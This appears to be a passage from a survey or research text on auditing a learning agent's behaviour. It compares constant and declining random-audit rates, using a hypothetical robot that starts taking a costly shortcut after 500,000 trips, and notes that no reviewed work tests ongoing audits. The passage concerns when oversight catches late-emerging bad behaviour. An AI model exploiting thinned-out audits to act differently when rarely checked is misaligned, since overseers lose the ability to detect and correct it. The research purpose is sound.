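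Audits also have to continue, because new situations can keep arising. Auditing at a constant rate of 1% takes 10,000 queries over a million trips. Auditing trip t with probability 100/t, or always while t is below 100, takes only about 1,000, but it is slow to detect problems that start late. If the robot starts taking the muddy shortcut at trip 500,000 and loses 1 on each trip, the constant rate produces ten audits of the shortcut within about 1,000 trips, while the declining rate takes about 53,000 trips.

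None of the works discussed here tests a query rule that includes ongoing random audits. The closest evidence comes from AERO, where the oracle checked labels that the ensemble had assigned without a query, but AERO does not use such checks to decide when to resume querying.
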